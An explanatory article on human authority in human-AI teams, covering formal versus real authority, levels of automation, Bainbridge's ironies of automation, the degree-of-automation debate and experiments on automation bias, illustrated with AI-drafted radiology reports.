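# Human authority in human-AI teams: who decides, and what keeps override real

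## What does it mean for a human to be in charge of an AI teammate?

In human-AI teaming, people and AI systems each do part of a shared task. An AI teammate is a system that does its share and communicates with the people doing the rest. Examples include a coding agent that edits files and asks a programmer for permission to continue, and software that drafts a hospital's X-ray reports. Researchers dispute whether "teammate" is the right word for such software. The arrangement usually comes with a rule that a person is in charge. That person may override the machine by rejecting, changing or stopping what it proposes or does. Often the person defers instead, adopting the machine's answer in place of their own judgement. Deferring can be sensible, since the machine may be right.

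Research on these arrangements grew out of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan (2020) divides the field's early decades, from 1940 to 1985, into three phases. In his account, researchers first studied displays and controls, then modelled the operator as one part of a closed loop of communication and control, and then turned to computers that help operators decide or carry out the decision. By the end of that period, many operators mostly watched. Bainbridge (1983) described automatically controlled plants in which a person was expected to take over only when conditions became abnormal.

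In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee applied the findings of this research to AI, reasoning that people and automation in the older experiments had already depended on each other to reach a common goal. AI agents, programs built on language models that take many steps without a person directing each one, have since added to the overseer's job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces three ideas of the "human in the loop" that now apply to the same user: the person who prevents harm, from aviation; the person who authorises consequential actions, from autonomous weapons; and the person whose corrections become training data, from machine learning. That user also has their own work to finish with the agent's help.

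### Formal and real authority

The distinction that matters most for all of these cases is between formal and real authority. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Different people often hold the two. For example, shareholders have the right to control a company's board but limited power over it. Top executives may dominate the board, but they often rubber-stamp their own divisions' projects.

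Their explanation is information. In their model a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) can carry out one project, or none, from a set that looks identical at the start. Some projects are bad enough that picking blind is worse than doing nothing. Each party spends effort on learning what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. A principal who has learned the payoffs takes the best project, worth B. A principal who has not must rely on the agent's proposal, which is the agent's own favourite and worth only αB to the principal on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two parties' interests coincide. The principal's expected payoff is then

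u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of becoming informed. The middle term is the rubber stamp. The principal could reverse the agent at any time and chooses not to, because accepting the proposal beats guessing. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the agent's proposal settles 72 per cent of cases, although the principal has the last word in every one of them.

Aghion and Tirole discuss several things that lower E or make intervention harder, including overload, urgent decisions and authority split among several superiors. They also remark that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have to accept it.

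Only some of this theory applies to machines. A good part of it concerns how having more real authority motivates a subordinate to try harder, which isn't relevant to report-drafting software. The part about information carries over well. E becomes the chance that the person has formed an independent view of the case, and α becomes a rough measure of how well the answer the machine recommends serves the person's purpose.

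Radiology shows the split in everyday work. In June 2026, HOPPR began selling Presto, which turns findings from the AI models a practice has selected into a draft report in each radiologist's own template (Imaging Technology News, *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows*, 2026). The same month, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, had given breakthrough designation to two systems that interpret chest X-rays and draft the report. The designation speeds up review but is not an approval. A third developer, Harrison.ai, announced the same designation in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

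There is little doubt that humans hold formal authority over AI in medicine. A 2026 consultation draft of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* leaves medicolegal responsibility with UK radiologists whether or not they used AI, and requires them to verify any report that a language model wrote. The College's existing guidance, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. releases guidance on integrating AI into radiology workflow*, takes the same position on responsibility. Legal responsibility in the United States also still rests largely with physicians (AJMC, March 2026).

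Real authority depends on what the human does before signing. Suppose the software marks a shadow on a chest X-ray as pneumonia and drafts a sentence saying so. One radiologist opens the image first, compares it with last year's, recognises an old scar and deletes the sentence. Another has forty studies waiting, reads the draft, glances at the image, finds the sentence plausible and signs. Both reports carry a radiologist's name and the same legal weight, but in the second case the software made the diagnosis. That would be true even if the patient did have pneumonia, because real authority depends on who settled the question, whether or not they were right. No one can tell from the signed report alone whether the radiologist agreed after a careful reading or simply let the draft through.

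The Royal College of Radiologists wants AI analysis to be complete and available before a human reporter starts on the images. This order favours the AI's draft. It puts the radiologist in roughly the same position as the thesis examiner, with a finished document to review and more waiting.

### How much the machine does

Formal and real authority concern who decides, while a second set of ideas concerns how much of the work the machine does. The best known of these is a ten-level scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots had some appeal for the job, but nobody yet knew how to build them, so Sheridan and Verplank laid out the possibilities between full manual control and full autonomy.

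*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the later, condensed version of the scale that most readers know. The right-hand column below adds a radiology example to illustrate each level.

| Level | What the computer does | The same level for an X-ray report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The radiologist reads the image and writes the report alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Software lists every diagnosis that could fit |
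| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Software shows the three likeliest diagnoses |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software proposes one diagnosis |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Software drafts the report and files it once the radiologist signs |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The draft goes out after ten minutes unless the radiologist stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Software files the report and notifies the radiologist |
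| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The radiologist can look up filed reports |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Software alerts the radiologist to the reports it selects |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No radiologist is involved |

A radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report works at level 5 of the scale. Up to that level, nothing happens without the person's consent. At level 6 the computer acts unless the person objects, and from level 7 the person can at most correct what the computer has already done. The scale is therefore a fairly good guide to formal authority.

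The scale is a poorer guide to real authority, which a person can lose even at low levels. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when a computer filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they were. That can happen at level 3. At level 5, a radiologist who signs every draft without reading it still has the right of approval, but gives the patient about as much protection as level 7 would.

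The original table ran to three pages, and its title limited it to only "a single elemental decisive step". It broke each level into functions, such as requesting options, selecting an action, approving it and starting it, with arrows between the human's part and the computer's. Later users applied the short version to whole jobs and teams. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan as saying he was surprised at how seriously people took the levels.

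Producing a radiology report involves many decisive steps, so one number can't describe how much of the work a machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens partly addressed this problem in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A machine can do a lot at one stage and little at another.

For the drafted X-ray report, the level of automation varies by stage. The software acquires the image automatically, but the radiologist may also draw on the patient's symptoms, earlier images and blood tests. Analysis is highly automated, because the software has detected and classified abnormalities before the radiologist looks. At the choosing stage, the software proposes one text, which is level 4, and the radiologist accepts or edits it. The software acts only after the radiologist signs, which is level 5. The same software may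 also do a separate job at about level 7, such as moving a suspected brain haemorrhage to the top of the worklist by itself and flagging the change.

The stages also clarify what changed with the new products. Older tools highlighted a spot for the radiologist to assess and write up, as Palmer describes, while the newer ones process the whole image and draft many of the findings. The machine now does part of the choosing as well as the analysis, but the radiologist still signs the report. Human factors researchers call this a higher degree of automation, meaning that the machine does more of the work, from gathering information to acting, and the person does less. They have studied its effects on the person at length.

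### What can go wrong for the person in charge

Five terms recur in that research, and they are easy to mix up.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching and checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice from the machine. A radiologist reviewing an AI-drafted report makes an error of omission by overlooking a fracture that the draft leaves out, and an error of commission by signing off on the draft's finding of pneumonia when the scan actually shows a scar.

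Complacency means checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Riley, writing about the misuse of automation (overreliance), separate failures of monitoring from biases in decisions. Complacency is a monitoring failure, and automation bias is a decision bias. A radiologist who has stopped opening the images behind "normal" drafts after some months without a surprise may be complacent. A colleague who opens every image but still relies on the draft to decide what is there shows automation bias without complacency. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, since a missed fracture could come from either. Checking a machine rarely is reasonable, not complacent, if it is nearly always right and its errors do little harm.

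Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. It is a state of knowledge at a given moment, whereas the first two terms describe habits. A radiologist can lack it through no fault of their own, for instance when returning to a half-read scan after a phone call.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of taking over from automation after a period of only watching it. Low situation awareness is central to the problem, and the National Academies committee traces it to problems with monitoring and trust, poor feedback from the system, and people being less engaged when they have less to do. A radiologist would face this problem if they had skimmed drafts all night and suddenly had to read a complicated scan without one.

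Finally, skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, and it takes much longer to set in. Someone who is only out of the loop can recover by reviewing the case, but spending more time on the image will not restore a lost ability to read it.

Another problem is that trainees may never learn to read the image themselves. The Royal College of Radiologists is worried about this in its draft, and wants AI marks on a layer that a department can switch off, so that trainees form their own interpretation first.

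### What an effective override needs

Mitchell and colleagues summarise the EU AI Act as requiring human overseers of high-risk systems to be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, and disregard, reverse or override them. They object that governance frameworks list such abilities but barely address whether anyone can realistically exercise them at each decision. Whether a person can depends on four conditions, which must all hold in the same case.

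The person has to notice the problem. This is hardest with omissions, because a draft that leaves out a fracture contains no wrong sentence to object to. Only a separate look at the image, or some other signal, will reveal the omission.

Noticing a possible error helps little unless the person can also judge the case better than the machine. A radiologist may know the patient's history, have seen earlier images, or be trained to recognise a scar. Without any such advantage, an override is a guess and may be a false override, which replaces a correct machine output with a wrong one. The uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't overrule the agent for this reason.

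The human also needs time to act and a means of acting. Designers can overlook even the means. Johnson and colleagues point out that level 6 of the undersea scale, in its original wording, has the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the accompanying table of functions includes no stop function. With AI agents, time is often scarcer than the means, because agents produce intermediate steps faster than a user can meaningfully review them.

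The last condition is that the person is free to act. Someone may see the error, know the right answer and be able to correct it, but still hesitate because disagreeing with the AI can have bad consequences for them. An employer who counts reports per hour discourages corrections, since each one takes time. The law may discourage them too. According to AJMC, whether radiologists agreed or disagreed with an AI finding may affect future malpractice outcomes. It is not yet clear whether agreeing or disagreeing will be riskier for the radiologist, and a cautious doctor might reasonably worry about both.

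## How should work be divided, and what does the division do to the person in charge?

The obvious way to divide work between people and machines is to give each task to whichever does it better. Human factors researchers call this division "function allocation". Most accounts of it start with a list of 11 statements comparing people with the machines of the day, published in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts.

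| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
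| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list means designers should automate everything in the right-hand column and leave the rest to people. Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious than many who later used it, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build. Fitts himself called the attempt "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962, as *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) recounts.

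Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argued against dividing work this way. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They rejected the assumption that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the job unchanged. In their view, automation changes the work itself, and people then have to adapt their skills and routines. For example, a radiologist whose software drafts the reports no longer does most of the writing, but now has to check a finished text for omissions, a task that isn't on the 1951 list. Dekker and Woods would have designers ask how people and machines can get along together, instead of who does what.

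De Winter and Dodou think the list should be judged as a scientific theory, by how well it predicts which tasks organisations automate, and that its critics expect the wrong thing of it. They argue that it predicts well, because machines have taken over routine and repetitive work while people have kept diagnosis and planning. Later allocation methods include more variables, such as the person's workload, but tend to apply only to narrow cases, and researchers have tried many of them only in laboratories. De Winter and Dodou also complain that talk of human-machine cooperation is hard to test and doesn't tell an engineer whether to automate a particular function.

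This is a reasonable defence of the list as a prediction, but it offers little to the person in charge, because a rule for assigning tasks one by one ignores the job that the person's remaining tasks add up to. Part of the defence is also out of date. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou wrote that people in highly automated systems still had the work of perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising. Software that drafts X-ray reports now perceives patterns, and coding agents do some of all three. Jordan, another early critic, pointed out in 1963 that once someone can describe a person's function in machine terms, a machine can replace the person. The rule that a human is in charge may well remain after people have lost every advantage on the list.

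Most people who cite the list leave out the 1951 report's warnings about that position. Fitts and his co-authors urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines failed. They added that controllers can't decide intelligently in an emergency unless they have understood the traffic for a short time beforehand.

### Bainbridge's ironies

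Three decades later, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the reasons for such caution in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also automate only what they can work out how to automate, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them.

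Allocation by leftovers, which gives people the tasks that remain after automation, is still a respectable method. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, first asks whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. It divides the tasks between people and machines only if either answer is no.

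In the plants Bainbridge describes, operators were left mostly with monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it failed. People are bad at monitoring, and Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display where little happened. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen it work for months will not be looking. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without paying attention to them. The automatic controls may also compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until it is too large to control.

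The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors by more exact criteria, so even a perfectly attentive operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the owners automated because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". The description fits an overseer whose only advantage was supposed to be better judgement, but it fits less well when the person knows something the machine does not, as when a radiologist recognises an old scar from last year's image.

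Taking over is harder still. An operator who controls a plant by hand keeps a running set of predictions and plans, which takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been watching has to act quickly on minimal information, with skills that may have faded from disuse. Takeovers also happen when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, which is when an operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

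Some of Bainbridge's remedies concern the division of work. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure would unfold within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and where engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. If a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods, and at a pace, that the person can follow, even when that sacrifices some of the technical efficiency the owners were paying for. Checking also adds to the operator's work. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators went on making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

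### What 18 experiments found

Bainbridge argued from plant experience and scattered studies. By 2014 there were enough experiments for a meta-analysis, led by Linda Onnasch. It tested the hypothesis that a higher degree of automation improves results and lightens the workload while the automation works, but makes things worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues restate the hypothesis in a 2020 paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

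The meta-analysis covered 18 studies from 1990 onwards that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each study, first by how much the machine did and then by how people fared. They treated outcomes as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, for each study and averaged the results. Tau is +1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

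| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on a second, simultaneous task while it works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |

The benefit in routine conditions is the firmest of these results. The workload result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, and two studies found that more automation strongly increased workload. Five studies found a loss of situation awareness, four found no difference and two found a gain. Five of the nine studies of breakdowns found that people did worse when more had been automated. Because these figures are based on rankings, they don't show how much worse anyone performed.

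Onnasch and colleagues then asked where along the four stages of a task the losses grow. Six of the studies had compared automation that stops at analysis with automation that also helps choose the action. In those six, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown dropped to −0.90. They attribute this to people keeping a better grasp of the situation when they choose an action themselves. They found no safe middle setting, since each increase in automation seemed to bring some loss. But they advised keeping people involved in choosing and acting wherever a return to manual control is a serious concern. Software that drafts X-ray reports already goes beyond analysis into helping choose the action.

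The evidence for a figure as strong as −0.90 is thin. Only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey, Onnasch and Reichenbach ran both. It is still plausible that the damage grows at the boundary between analysing and choosing, and much of the later design advice depends on that boundary.

In the studies of manual recovery, "failure" meant that the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task themselves. An AI system that is wrong usually keeps running and gives an answer that looks like its other answers. The meta-analysis covers that case only indirectly, by counting errors of omission and commission as signs of lost situation awareness.

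### Does the trade-off hold for experts?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in realistic simulators, doubt that these findings apply to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military staff a task outside their expertise. The four studies show little of the expected pattern. Airline pilots did better with more automation in routine conditions, but air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure. One study of drone control found no routine benefit from more automation, and another found worse performance. Only the air traffic study tested people after a breakdown.

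Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) offered their own experiment as evidence against the meta-analysis. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* reports a test of licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out procedures on the plant's pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it had been predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance in failures did not appear.

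The data were from 2002 and belonged to a longer series, which the two researchers re-analysed. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning report a companion experiment in a French simulator. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect awareness, workload or performance during failures. However, most participants were engineers working alone, and using the computerised procedures was optional. In a third study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the records for moments when crews had fallen out of the loop, narrowed them to 17 probable cases, and concluded after expert review that the expected losses had not occurred.

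Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the support itself disappears or gives wrong instructions. Their strongest point is that no crew faced such a failure. A valve in the plant stuck, but the computerised procedures kept working correctly, and better support may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure conditions.

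They had doubts about the measurements too. In the awareness test, operators had to say how important various plant readings were at a given moment, which they might know from general training without knowing what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The operators' ratings of their own difficulties with being out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning had reported but discounted because objective performance had not suffered.

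This disagreement reflects a wider one about whether degrees of automation are a useful idea at all. The human factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley both defended the idea in 2018. According to the National Academies committee's summary, they argue that the scales show the various ways of sharing control and let researchers link automation systematically to workload, awareness and performance. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that practitioners keep giving the scales up. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had started with rigid levels and dropped them because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that don't fit a ranked order. Jamieson and Skraaning also tried to rank six nuclear scenarios by level of automation, using logs of the automatic devices, and found that almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula.

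Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that more automation need not reduce experts' awareness, and that the meta-analysis is a poor basis for confident predictions about control rooms. They haven't shown that experts cope well when the automation itself goes wrong. Wickens and colleagues are right about that gap, but their own evidence doesn't fill it, because the single study of professionals after a breakdown found no effect in either direction. They conclude that the question is open, which seems correct.

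A rail signalling study comes closer to the missing test. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, studied six experienced signallers from a large London signal box on a simulator of the area they controlled every day. Each worked three half-hour sessions, one setting every train's route by hand, one using fixed automatic routes, and one using a system that chose routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. Halfway through each session, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The route-choosing system was unreliable in such disruptions because its algorithms didn't allow for every circumstance, so signallers using it had to correct it as well as deal with the closure.

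The most automated condition had the best results overall. Average performance against the timetable was 85 per cent, compared with 82 for fixed routes and 75 by hand, though the gap between 85 and 82 was not statistically significant. Performance also varied least from one signaller to another. Workload was lowest in that condition, even after the closure, but it also rose most, from 1.8 to 3.7 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.3 to 4.4 for fixed routes and 4.4 to 5.5 by hand. Signallers using the most automated system had spent much more of their time watching, and they suddenly had to get involved.

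Bainbridge would have predicted that jump, but it does not show that anyone handled the disruption badly. The simulator gave one score for the whole session, so Balfe and colleagues could not separate performance before the closure from performance after it. They did not measure situation awareness, and half an hour is short compared with a shift. The study still suggests that the intermediate option deserves more attention, since fixed routes delivered most of the benefit with a steadier workload.

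### Responsibility without the means to use it

A division of work can also be faulty from the start if it makes a person responsible for an outcome but withholds the authority or information they need to affect it. Woods and other human factors researchers describe this as a mismatch between responsibility and authority. Bainbridge gives an early example of an operator whose job is "very boring but very responsible" and who has no opportunity to acquire or maintain the abilities the responsibility requires. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

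In their 2014 review, *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation*, Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett explain that dividing a task creates extra work because the parties have to coordinate. Each party must therefore be capable of each function the plan assigns to it, and of all of them together, including the coordination. Someone who allocates functions one at a time, as Fitts's list encourages, can easily check the first requirement and forget the second, so a plan can look sensible and still assign someone more than they can handle. For example, a radiologist may be able to verify any single draft report but not all of a day's drafts, at the rate the software produces them and between phone calls. The hospital has to establish that the radiologist can verify them all before it can reasonably hold the radiologist responsible for every one.

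The person in charge may lack authority or information, and the two problems need different remedies. A bigger "reject" button will not help a radiologist who lacks information. A signaller may see exactly what the routing system is about to do wrong and need a way to stop it. The London signallers improvised one by placing electronic reminders, a safety device for keeping trains off a section of track, to steer the routing system away from choices they did not want. They used the reminders far more with that system than in the other two conditions, although all three involved the same closed platform.

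### Designing for interdependence

If the trouble starts with handing out tasks separately, designers could begin instead with what the parties need from each other. Johnson and colleagues, who criticised the ten-level scale of automation, developed interdependence analysis to do this. An analyst breaks the job into steps and lists the capacities each step requires. For each capacity, the analyst asks whether the party doing the step can manage alone, can manage but not reliably, needs help, or cannot do it at all. The analyst then asks whether any other party could help, and whether that help would be essential or just make the step faster or more dependable.

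The answers become design requirements. When one party depends on another, each must be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary. The machine may therefore need information from the person as well.

For detecting fractures on X-rays, a Fitts-style comparison would test whether software or radiologists miss fewer and assign the task to the better performer. An interdependence analysis might instead find that the software detects most fractures but has no information about where the patient fell, while the radiologist knows about the fall but is reading the fortieth image of the evening. Each could make the other more reliable. The design would then need a way to include the radiologist's knowledge in the analysis before the draft is finished and a way to show the radiologist where the software had low confidence, neither of which a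 comparison of error rates would have identified.

*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) builds on a review by Roth and colleagues, who treat allocation as exploring the trade-offs among alternative arrangements. They also want designers to examine how people and machines depend on each other in both routine and unexpected conditions. A design team that did so would at least have to ask, before installing anything, what the person will know and be able to do when the machine is wrong.

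The National Academies committee calls Johnson and colleagues' methods promising, but it finds few methods for analysing interactions between people and machines in this much detail. Drawing on an experiment by Enstrom and Rouse, Bainbridge warns that when people and computers share work more closely, the person must know which tasks the computer is handling, and how. Otherwise the pair will have the same problems as a human team that has not settled who is responsible for what.

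## Why do people accept a machine's wrong answer?

However designers divide the work, the person in charge usually still has some checking to do. Many of these checks have a right answer that the person could find by looking, such as whether a gauge is in its red zone. Even then, people sometimes accept a machine's wrong answer, and since the 1990s psychologists have measured how often. Judgement calls are a separate problem because they have no agreed answer to check against.

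### Students with a fallible aid

The psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, studied whether a computer aid makes people less watchful or whether they would miss the same events without it. Their 1999 paper, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, was the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

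Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

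| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The first row counts errors of omission and the second counts errors of commission. Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. The aid still improved overall performance by about five events in a hundred. It helped with the events it handled correctly but introduced errors that unaided students almost never made. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful the missed events would be.

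The students believed the aid could make mistakes. On average they put its reliability at about 81 or 82 per cent, when it was really 94, and they all remembered afterwards that the gauges and map were accurate. Telling people that a machine makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough to stop them accepting its wrong answers, because these students already overestimated how often it was wrong.

### An engine fire that wasn't there

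Professionals might be more careful than students in a laboratory, who have little to lose. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the researchers reminded them of five indicators of an engine fire besides the computer's alert message.

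In flight, the computer then falsely reported an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Although a real fire is worse than a lost engine, caution does not explain their decision, because they knew the right rule and did not apply it. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

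Mosier and colleagues also found that some pilots misremembered what they had seen. When describing how they had reached their decisions, these pilots were likely to "remember" cues that would be expected in the situation but had not been present. A pilot who believes the other indicators confirmed the fire has no reason to think they skipped a check, and so learns nothing from the mistake. For the same reason, asking people whether they verified the machine's answer is a poor way to find out.

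### A second person, and someone to answer to

An obvious remedy is to add another person. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) compared 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone, using the same simulation and a similar aid. In each crew, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

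The pairs did no better than students working alone. Skitka reports that, across all conditions, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31 per cent, and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. If two people each missed 31 per cent of events independently, both would miss the same one only about 10 per cent of the time, so a second watcher should have helped a great deal. One likely reason the second watcher didn't help is that both students relied on the same aid, so they were likely to stop looking at the same moments. The multiplication problems probably also contributed to the lapses.

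The research on holding people accountable is less consistent. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable they held pilots for their performance and found no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Since this comparison came after the fact, it may only show that conscientious pilots check more. In another student experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did reduce errors by holding students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Professional pilots may already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them, though that is a guess.

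### Where attention goes

Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that the two problems overlap, because both depend on how people allocate attention.

In one account, a person has more to watch than they can watch closely, so they leave one task to a machine that seems dependable and turn their attention to the others. This usually does no harm, because the machine is usually right. But each hour without a problem makes the arrangement seem justified, so the person checks a little less and, without noticing, loses track of the raw information. When the machine fails, they may make errors of omission or commission because they haven't taken in the evidence that would expose the failure.

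Inattention easily explains omissions. Commissions are harder to explain, because a directive prompts people to look, and in Skitka's experiment the gauge that contradicted it was on the same screen. People may not look at the gauge, may read it correctly but decide that the computer knows better, or may look at it without taking in what it shows. Most people would call only the second of these a bias in judgement. Requiring people to look at the gauge would help those who skip it, but would do little for those who look without taking it in.

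Some of the best evidence that people miss a machine's failures when other tasks compete for their attention comes from a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. People who monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand often missed its failures, while those who only monitored it rarely did. The failures were equally visible in both conditions, so competition for attention explains the difference.

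One of Skitka's results fits this account less well. If students using the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick task, their tracking should have improved, but it did not. They also rated the work no easier than the unaided group did. Their attention may have gone to reading the aid's messages, or they may have relaxed. The account is flexible enough to fit either explanation and doesn't distinguish between them.

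### What weakens the check

Parasuraman and Manzey attribute the tendency to stop checking to a combination of the person, the machine and the circumstances. Four influences come up repeatedly in the research.

People learn how reliable a machine is mainly by using it, but their experience is a biased sample because they remember the wrong answers they accepted without noticing as successes. Their trust can therefore grow too high, then fall too low when they do notice an error. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, describes clinicians whose trust fell sharply after they saw an AI system make a mistake, even when its performance was still within the expected range.

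Workload matters because other tasks compete for the attention needed to monitor the machine. The 1993 experiment suggests that a radiologist who monitors it well with an empty worklist might do so poorly with a full one.

Checking also has a cost, and it is often reasonable not to pay it. Suppose a machine is wrong with probability p, a check would catch the error with probability d, and catching it would prevent a loss L. A check that costs c in time and effort is worthwhile when

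p·d·L > c

If an aid is wrong 6 per cent of the time, a check that always works is worthwhile when the effort it takes is less than 6 per cent of the loss from an error. Checking becomes less worthwhile as the machine improves, which may be one reason why people miss rare errors more often. The person who checks also makes the effort immediately, while the loss may fall later on somebody else, such as a patient. Skitka described the temptation to Aviation Today with the question "Why should I bother to scan and monitor?" In the student experiment, though, checking took only a glance at another part of the screen, so effort alone is a weak explanation for why students followed two-thirds of the wrong directives.

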